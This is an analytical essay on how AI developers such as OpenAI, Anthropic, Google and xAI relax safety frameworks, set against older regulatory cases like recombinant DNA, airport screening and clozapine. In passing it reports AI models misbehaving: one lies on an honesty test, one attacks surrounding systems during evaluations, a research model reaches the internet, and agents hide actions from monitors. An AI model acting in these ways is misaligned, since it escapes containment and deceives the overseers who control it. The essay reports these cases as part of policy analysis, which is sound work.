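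The dispute seemed more important after the Hugging Face break-in in July, because the disputed safeguards concern this kind of danger. However, the break-in involved a different model, and nobody has shown that those safeguards would have stopped it. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring every internal run in which models used tools. Based on later tests, it also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, so the weakness lay in internal use.

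Google and xAI have had similar disputes. Google promises new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On February 12, 2026, it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that the older evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. It later added that it had carried out further evaluations. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model. His suspicion is reasonable, but Google doesn't seem to have confirmed it.

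In August 2025, xAI wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with models that act on their own, as coding agents do.

### How OpenAI squared the halt rule with releasing Astra

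OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, within days of rating the model Critical in cybersecurity. It did so despite its rule that development must halt at that level until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI did not mention the rule when it announced the rating, so its interpretation of the rule can only be inferred from its actions.

On August 7, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, it paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On August 18, some training and evaluation of Astra was continuing under the new controls, but many other workloads and OpenAI's largest planned training run were still on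 hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. On September 1, it declared Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, set out the safeguards that a Critical model needs.

OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. It could argue that the rule took effect only with the finding on September 1, by which time it had specified the safeguards. This fits the rule's wording, but it would let a company avoid the halt by specifying its safeguards before it completes the finding. OpenAI could also argue that the controls it announced on August 7 already amounted to a specified standard. That is harder to accept, because they were a list of measures with no stated level of performance.

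Even the September announcement reported test results without setting a passing score. OpenAI wrote that safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for serious cyberattacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests that Astra didn't refuse still had to get past classifiers and monitoring. In another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, researchers gave the models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

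These improvements are real and support OpenAI's claim that it had better safeguards. They can't show that the safeguards met a Critical standard, because OpenAI has not published the scores it required. OpenAI probably followed the exact wording of the halt rule, or came close, but it did not keep its separate promise to update the framework first. Some people had read the rule as a promise to stop, but OpenAI only slowed down partially, for several weeks.

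OpenAI also expected to loosen Astra's new safeguards. It wrote that they would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and that it would keep adjusting them to reduce interruptions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but for software developers who connect to the model directly, the task ends. OpenAI didn't say what rate of mistaken interruptions or missed attacks would lead it to change the safeguards.

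### Looser models for vetted users

In October 2024, before it had any ASL-3 safeguards in place, Anthropic outlined a scheme for loosening them for vetted users. It planned to judge partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use, and to treat this vetting as a "compensating control" for weaker safeguards elsewhere. The clearest result is one model, released in September 2026 as Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users.

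OpenAI's version, a programme called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks such as penetration testing, in which experts break into a system with its owner's permission. In August 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* linked to its own report that OpenAI had loosened restrictions on GPT-5.6-Cyber for trusted security researchers.

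On November 5, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates as Critical, to selected Red customers and said it would extend access to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. The same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, to the whole Red tier. It makes sense to widen access to an older model when a stronger one arrives if defenders have already used the older model to find and fix flaws.

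It is less clear whether they had enough time with the new one. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped OpenAI develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers, with proposed patches. If those are all it had disclosed, hundreds of exploitable flaws had no fix on the way when the first customers got access.

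The companies justify all these relaxations on the basis that the users are trustworthy, but they have published very little about whether that is true. For example, neither appears to have reported how many fake applications get through. OpenAI said it was seeing more attempts by malicious groups to misuse its models or copy them by distillation, and such groups have a strong incentive to target vetted accounts.

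### How pauses ended

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored code execution in a more restricted form fairly quickly, then decided for each workload whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

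The company tied the end of these restrictions to requirements and set no date. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff couldn't continue for "as long as it takes to get there". The requirements covered isolation from the internet, separation between systems, and monitoring. For example, if a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they should pause the activity.

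These conditions were sensible but insufficient. About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large training run, a research model reached the internet and the company paused again, this time for 11 days. The second failure suggests that OpenAI had ended the first pause too early, or at least that its tests had missed something. But the second pause is evidence that the company will reimpose a restriction after lifting one.

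OpenAI justified resuming in October with the results of its own attempts to break its containment. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, it said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort. The Straits Times reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI also made it normal practice to train frontier models with no live internet access, a restriction it now considers the responsible course.

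Anthropic's pause has not ended. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would postpone the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), he called this a precaution and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. Anthropic wants to improve its protection of model weights and its alignment standards first, and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic itself will judge whether that progress is sufficient, and there is no published measure of what would be.

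The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. Karnofsky's supporters can cite it as evidence that a company will slow down without a rule forcing it to. Critics can answer that Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, which a company facing a real threshold could not do. Anthropic's shares rose by 8%, so investors don't seem to have minded a six-week delay, though this doesn't show how they would react to a two-year one. Anthropic may also be moving back towards written rules on slowing down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

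### The cases compared

The table sorts the main cases by what the developer relaxed and why. The reason listed for the insider exclusion is inferred from Karnofsky's later remarks.

| Case | Date | Kind of relaxation | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's full weights | November 2019 | Removal | New evidence: no strong sign of misuse |
| Anthropic's testing interval | October 2024 | Lower written requirement | Infeasibility: rushed tests |
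| OpenAI's removal of persuasion | April 2025 | Lower written requirement | None of the usual ones: a narrower definition of harm |
| Anthropic's insider exclusion | May 2025 | Lower written requirement | Probably infeasibility |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | February 2026 | Lower written requirement | Competition and infeasibility |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Disputed application | OpenAI denied that the rule applied |
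| Fable 5's biology classifier | August 2026 | Narrower safeguard | Better safeguard: more precise rules |
| OpenAI's large training run | August 2026 | Lifted pause | Better safeguards |
| Release of Astra | September 2026 | Disputed application of the halt rule | Better safeguards |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Vetted access | Vetted users |
| OpenAI's training after the September incident | October 2026 | Lifted pause | Better safeguards |
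| GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | Vetted access | Vetted users |

Since GPT-2, none of these developers has relaxed anything because new evidence showed that a model was less dangerous than the developer had thought. We would expect this if such evidence is very hard to get, as the biology trials suggest. It also means nobody has yet seen how a developer would handle a case for relaxation based on such evidence, which is the case people usually have in mind when they say mistaken safeguards should be removable.

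Developers gave very different reasons for loosening safeguards in use than for lowering written requirements. When they loosened a safeguard in use or lifted a pause, they mostly claimed to have something better or to know who the users were, and outsiders could in principle check both claims. They lowered written requirements mostly because they found them too hard to meet, too damaging to their competitive position, or outside the kind of harm they wanted to cover, and none of these reasons implies that the danger had fallen.

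This fits the critics' prediction that companies drop promises when the time comes to keep them. It also fits Karnofsky's explanation that the companies promised things they didn't know how to do. The two accounts differ on motive, and these cases don't show which is right, but both are reasons to trust a safeguard that a developer already runs more than one it has promised for later. Even when Anthropic made its largest cut to its commitments, it kept the protections it already had in place.

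The timing of these changes supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before first applying it, and dropped its implied commitment to pause when its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching a higher threshold within two years. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have removed persuasion from its framework because a model was about to cross the persuasion threshold.

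As far as the companies have disclosed, no one outside the company had a veto in any of these cases. Even OpenAI's internal checks are partly optional. The company wrote in November that its safety decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with its advisory group and overseen by a board committee.

This record is incomplete because developers choose what to announce. A company can make a classifier less sensitive without telling anyone, and the public did not know about the eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's biology protections until the company disclosed it. The stated reasons may also differ from the real ones. Anthropic's published explanation of version 3.0 is unusually full because Karnofsky chose to write about the pressure he had felt. No one at OpenAI has written anything comparable about persuasion.

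The record also makes the more open companies look worse. Anthropic logs every version of its policy, so anyone can count the times it relaxed a rule, while a developer with vague rules or none has nothing specific to relax. Williams and Freund's worry about imitation is similarly hard to test, because a company that follows Anthropic's example might write a weaker rule to begin with.

It's possible to say how developers justify relaxing a safeguard, but there is no count of how often they considered it and decided against it. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a public example of restraint, and there may be many others that nobody announced.

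## How other fields have removed safeguards once imposed

AI developers have had staged frameworks only since 2023, so few of their safeguards have been considered for removal. Regulators in older fields have been deciding whether to remove safeguards for decades, and their records can be used to test the claim that safeguards are permanent once added. Five well-documented American cases can show how removal happens and what tends to delay it, but not how common it is.

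### Recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Many used K-12, a laboratory strain of the human gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people, although no such accident had happened. Scientists recommended precautions at a meeting at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biomedical research, replaced these with its own guidelines on June 23, 1976 (*Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*, 1976).

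The guidelines worked somewhat like a staged framework. Talbot (1983) explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that they set required levels of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment meant measures such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, while biological containment meant using weakened organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Talbot, an NIH official, still called the risks hypothetical seven years after the guidelines were issued.

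The case for loosening NIH's rules on recombinant DNA research rested largely on evidence about K-12, a laboratory strain of E. coli. Volunteers who swallowed K-12 soon cleared it. NIH scientists also deliberately tried to cause something like the accident people feared. They put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into K-12, exposed mice to the bacteria, and reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less likely than the virus itself to infect the mice. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with K-12, which about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

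The first major revision of the 1976 NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research, in December 1978, had taken two and a half years. Fredrickson, who was the director of NIH at the time, calls it a long struggle in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. It was difficult partly because the guidelines contained no clear procedure for changing them, so proposing a change could look like an attempt to break the rules. Some members of Congress also seemed ready to create a new agency to regulate the research.

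NIH then adopted a procedure for revising the guidelines, in which its advisory committee discussed each proposal and any public comments in an open session and the director made the final decision. By July 1982 NIH had reissued the complete guidelines three more times. Reassuring evidence was also arriving during those years, so the procedure doesn't fully explain the changes. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks have much the same gap as the 1976 guidelines, and at NIH that gap seems to have delayed changes that the evidence supported.

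NIH also gave outsiders more of a say as it loosened the rules. The 1978 guidelines required a broader committee, and that December NIH added 14 members, six of whom were not biologists. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) uses this history to argue that scientists can regulate themselves. This is true in that scientists raised the alarm and proposed the precautions, but NIH, which controlled the laboratories' grants, decided when to drop them. An AI developer that relaxes its own safeguard does not answer to any comparable body.

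Nobody has traced an outbreak to the experiments that NIH freed from the stricter rules. The guidelines probably delayed American research by two or three years at most.

### Shoes and liquids at airports

Airport screening is the closest parallel to safeguards against a demonstrated AI capability, because the attack method still works and only the chance of detecting it can change. In December 2001, a passenger tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to the United States. According to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025), the government began requiring passengers to take off their shoes at security checks in 2006. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ended the requirement on July 8, 2025.

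Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, credited better technology and several layers of screening. As Ali (2025), in *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening*, reports, she also gave an assurance that the department had evaluated the equipment at each airport. This amounts to a claim that a better safeguard had replaced the old one. The benefits that the department advertised were of a different kind. The announcement, TSA's *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025), promised more hospitality and shorter waits. (The TSA, or Transportation Security Administration, is the part of DHS that runs the checkpoints.)

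The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, then sent undercover investigators through checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives. His classified report found that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). The public can't tell how often the scanners failed or whether another layer of screening would have caught what they missed. Still, the finding contradicts Noem's reason for the change.

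CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS restricted a key result to 13 people, none of them in the leadership of the TSA, the agency that had to fix the problem. Noem told lawmakers under oath that the department had carried out all the report's recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this. The department had also missed a 90-day deadline for stating whether it agreed with the findings. In April, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA withdraw the new policy.

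A short series of covert tests like these can settle whether scanners reliably catch bombs, a question that years without a bombing would leave open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators carry a simulated bomb through in a shoe 20 times and the scanners miss it 10 times. If the scanners really caught 90% of such bombs, a result that bad would occur in fewer than one audit in 100,000.

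The limit on liquids in hand baggage shows that a regulator can restore a safeguard when doubts arise about the technology that replaced it. After British police broke up a plot in August 2006 to destroy transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, many countries limited passengers to containers of about 100 millilitres. Some European airports dropped the limit once they had scanners that produce three-dimensional images. In September 2024 the European Union temporarily reimposed it at those airports, citing a technical problem with the scanners. The EU began approving scanners for larger containers again in 2025, and Heathrow, in London, lifted its limit in January 2026.

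### Clozapine

Clozapine treats severe schizophrenia that other medicines haven't helped. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1989, pharmacies generally needed a patient's blood test results before they could dispense it. From 2015, a single national programme managed this requirement, and doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol. The programme was a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), the FDA's name for extra safety requirements on a drug.

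The FDA stopped expecting people to take part in the clozapine safety programme on February 24, 2025 (FDA, *Information on Clozapine*, 2025), and removed the programme on June 13 (FDA, 2025). It had asked whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how much they monitored patients' blood in practice. In studies covering 20 years of data from different kinds of hospitals and insurers, the agency confirmed that the risk is greatest in the first 18 weeks and never falls to zero. It also found that doctors now understand the risk better and that medical training covers it more widely, but it did not conclude that the drug had become safer.

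In November 2024 two FDA advisory committees discussed the evidence. Their members generally wanted doctors to continue the blood tests, but no longer thought doctors had to report the results to a central programme. Patients and carers told the committees that the programme sometimes kept people from getting clozapine. The FDA therefore kept its strongest printed warning and its advice on testing, but removed the requirement that blocked a prescription when paperwork was missing. ASCP, an American society of specialists in psychiatric drugs, pointed out that pharmacies can now dispense clozapine without knowing the patient's blood count, and reminded doctors that the drug can also inflame the heart.

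Limiting access to clozapine can cause deaths, since doctors prescribe it to some patients at risk of suicide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programme prevents 2 deaths from infection among 10,000 patients who need the drug, but its paperwork keeps 500 of them from getting it. If going without treatment raises their chance of dying by one percentage point, the programme causes 5 deaths. The FDA did not publish a calculation like this when it announced the programme's removal, but it did weigh the harm from the safeguard against the harm from the drug.

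The programme also collected blood counts, so by ending it the FDA gave up part of the data that would show whether ending it was a mistake. The agency now asks doctors and patients to report side effects, but voluntary reports usually miss many cases. An AI developer could make the same error by switching off both a classifier and the record of what it flagged. The developer could avoid this by leaving the classifier running but no longer letting it block anything.

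### Nuclear power and the burden of justifying additions

One rule in American nuclear regulation works in the opposite direction to a one-way trigger, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to add a safeguard. It covers backfits, which are changes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires at a plant it has already licensed, because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* allows the NRC to require a backfit only if it would substantially increase the overall protection of the public and this increase justifies the cost, including the cost of shutting the plant during the work.

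There are large exceptions. The NRC doesn't have to meet this test if a plant is breaking existing rules, or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. The NRC adopted a version of the rule in 1985, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1987 because it left unclear whether the agency could consider costs when deciding what protection was adequate. The NRC issued a corrected version in June 1988. It can now consider cost only when deciding whether to require improvements beyond the adequate level, or when choosing between different ways of reaching that level.

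In an emergency, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a change first and document its reasons afterwards. When it weighs the costs and benefits of a backfit, it considers whether the change is interim or final and, if interim, what justifies imposing it. An AI developer that activated safeguards because it was unsure they were needed could similarly record that they were interim, and why. Anthropic came close to doing this with Claude Opus 4, but never recorded a final decision.

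The backfit rule slows the addition of safeguards but does not remove old ones, and complaints about a nuclear safety ratchet have continued for as long as the rule has existed. They often concern ALARA, the principle that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". A standard like this can tighten without any new decision. If shielding becomes cheaper, a lower dose becomes reasonably achievable, and the plant has to meet it even if the old dose was harmless. A requirement that an AI framework remain "state of the art", as in the European Union's Code of Practice, could have a similar effect.

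On July 1, 2026, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed removing the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) from its regulations and relying on numerical dose limits instead. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports the agency's view that ALARA had led to excessive caution at very low doses. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that the NRC had already left the term out of its new rules for advanced reactors in March. The agency was carrying out a May 2025 executive order that called for a "wholesale revision" of its rules, so its view, though possibly correct, is not independent evidence that the rules had tightened too far.

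The same day, the NRC proposed 17 other measures in a single 553-page document. One would make it harder for the agency to demand design changes after construction has begun. The chairman, Ho Nieh, wanted the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports the aim of faster and more consistent licensing, but warns against weakening public confidence in the NRC's independence.

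It is unclear whether the NRC can review so much at once. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes one of the agency's commissioners, who said that its most experienced staff were leaving and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. The NRC has also finalised what it calls the first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order, a rule that lets companies reuse test data from government reactor projects. Critics worried that the rule would lower standards, and the NRC added a section stating that it would not.

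This suggests a drawback of one-way rules that Karnofsky and the writers on regulatory ratchets don't stress. If an agency has no routine way to remove old requirements, complaints build up until a politician orders it to revise many of them at once, on a deadline. Reviewers then have less time for each change than if the changes had come up one at a time. The NRC's current programme fits this description, although the political demand for more nuclear power might have led to the same order anyway.

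### The Clean Water Act's one-way rule

The clearest rule against relaxing safeguards in American law concerns water pollution, and lawyers call it anti-backsliding. A factory or sewage works needs a permit that limits what it may discharge and lasts at most five years. Section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, which Congress added in February 1987, generally forbids regulators from loosening a permit's limits when they renew or change it.

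The text in the U.S. Code (2018) shows how far this is from an absolute ban. Regulators can loosen a limit in several situations, including these:

- The plant has changed substantially since it received the permit.
- New information has appeared that would have justified a looser limit at the time.
- The regulator made a technical or legal mistake in setting certain limits that rested on its own professional judgement.
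- Events outside the plant's control make a looser limit necessary, and no reasonable remedy exists.
- The plant installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still couldn't meet the limit.

Congress drew these exceptions narrowly. The exception for new information doesn't cover revised regulations, guidance or test methods, so a plant can't get a looser limit just because officials have changed how they measure pollution. A plant that missed its limit despite having proper equipment can have the limit loosened only to the level it achieved. No exception allows a limit looser than the current national standards for that kind of plant, or one that would make the water fail its quality standard.

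In *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules* (around 1989), Elder, who ran the permits office at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told officials how to apply these rules. In one example, a sewage works wants a looser limit on ammonia. The river already meets its ammonia standard, and new flow measurements suggest it would still do so under the looser limit. Elder says the limit can "possibly" be loosened. The new measurements aren't enough alone, because when regulators redivide the permitted pollution among dischargers, the exception for new information applies only if the total falls. But the works can try a separate route for clean waters, which requires it to satisfy the state's policy against letting them deteriorate.

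In another example, a factory has a limit of 1,000 milligrams of suspended solids per litre but discharges 6,000, despite having installed the right equipment and running it properly. The limit cannot be relaxed because the river doesn't meet its water quality standard, even though the factory appears to qualify for the last exception in the list.

Outsiders can also challenge a decision. In *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA*, a company asked a federal appeals court to overturn a 2017 permit, arguing in part that it broke the anti-backsliding rule. The EPA had to defend its reasons to judges who had no stake in the permit. They ruled against the company and found that the agency had properly applied one of the rule's exceptions.

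Several of these provisions would have applied to changes that AI developers have made. Under an equivalent rule, a developer could justify removing a biology classifier with a large new trial, but not by rewriting the capability threshold. A developer that wanted to drop a security standard as infeasible would first have to build the protections and show that they fell short. This requirement would have applied when Anthropic excluded more insiders and when it demoted state-level security to a recommendation for the industry. An equivalent of the limit on total pollution would also address the combined effect of several developers each loosening their safeguards a little, which no AI framework does.

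The exclusion of revised test methods would be harder to copy for AI. Testing methods for water pollution are mature, so a change in method seldom reveals much about the river. AI evaluations are new and often poor, and a better one may be the best evidence that an earlier finding was wrong. A sensible rule for AI would let a developer use a new test if outsiders agreed that it was at least as likely as the old one to detect a dangerous model.

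### What allowed safeguards to change

The cases disprove the claim that safeguards are never removed. They better support the weaker claim that removal is slow where the danger is proven.

| Case | Reason for the safeguard | Time before it was loosened | Ground for loosening | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A feared accident that had not happened | 2½ years | The danger was smaller than feared | NIH's director, advised by a committee that met in public | More loosening, and no known outbreak |
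| Shoes at airports | An attempted bombing | 19 years from the rule | Better scanners and layered screening | The secretary of homeland security | Covert tests contradicted the stated ground |
| Clozapine | A side effect that can kill | About 35 years from approval | Doctors understood the risk, and the programme limited access | FDA, advised by outside experts | Testing continues as advice |
| ALARA in nuclear power | Cancer risk assumed to exist at any dose | Decades, with removal proposed in 2026 | Little benefit at very low doses | NRC, under a presidential order | A final rule is pending |
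| Water permits | Pollution | Possible since the rule began in 1987 | Listed exceptions | EPA or a state, subject to the courts | At least one disputed permit upheld |

NIH imposed its rules because of a danger nobody had observed, and it began to relax them within three years. The airport and clozapine safeguards were responses to dangers that had already appeared, and they lasted for decades. This is roughly what we would expect from the distinction between provisional and demonstrated findings, but with only one quick case and two slow ones, the difference could easily have other causes. For example, biologists were well organised and had a strong interest in looser rules, while air passengers were not organised and were unlikely to argue with a security agency.

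Only NIH succeeded by showing that the original fear was exaggerated. The FDA accepted that the danger was unchanged and argued that a milder safeguard would now be enough, which may be a more realistic precedent for an AI developer that can't prove its model harmless. None of the decisions relied mainly on the argument that people could get the same dangerous thing elsewhere. This may only reflect the choice of cases, since a dangerous drug or a dirty river doesn't compete the way an AI model does.

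Removing the shoe rule went worst, and it was also the case where the organisation running the safeguard judged for itself that it was no longer necessary. The FDA doesn't sell clozapine, and it presented its evidence to outside experts in public before changing anything. Homeland Security announced its change first, and the damaging test results came to light later. A single bad case doesn't prove that self-judgement was the cause, but if the same covert tests had been run before July 2025, the department could have learned of the problem in time.

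### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI changes much faster than anything in these cases. Clozapine is the same molecule that the FDA approved in 1989, so 20 years of data about it still apply. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5.1 in about 16 months. Even the two and a half years that NIH spent studying K-12 is longer than most AI models stay on the market, and K-12 did not become more capable in that time. An AI developer therefore needs evidence that applies to a family of models, or a way to test each new model quickly.

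The FDA also had data that AI developers may lack. Severe neutropenia happens often enough for the agency to count cases, and it could compare them with the number of patients who had trouble getting the drug. A developer that hosts its AI model can count wrongly blocked requests within days, but it may never observe a biological attack that its classifier prevented. Evidence for relaxing a safeguard therefore accumulates quickly while evidence for keeping it hardly grows, even if the safeguard is working, so a developer that relied only on its data would relax too much.

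Deliberate tests can fill part of this gap. In cybersecurity, testers can attack real software in an isolated environment, much as undercover investigators test a checkpoint. No ethical test in biology can reproduce the whole danger, although NIH could at least expose mice to the bacteria it feared. Testers can still measure how often people get past a biology classifier. This helps a developer that wants to replace one safeguard with another, but not one that claims its model is harmless.

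Attackers also respond to what defenders do. People who want to misuse a model will look for whatever its developer has just unblocked, whereas neutropenia doesn't become more common because doctors have stopped reporting blood counts. Airport security also faces attackers who adapt, which is another reason to treat it as a better guide than medicine. But the loss of an airliner kills hundreds of people, and AI frameworks are concerned with harms that start in the thousands. An error that an airport regulator could correct after one attack might be intolerable if it allowed a biological attack.

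Finally, an AI developer usually writes the rule, runs the tests, sells the product and decides when to relax the safeguard. Homeland Security came closest to combining these roles, but its inspector general could run covert tests, and the department had a legal deadline for replying to him. It missed the deadline, which gave a senator a specific failure to criticize. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI have no such deadline to enforce if they find that a safeguard was removed too early.
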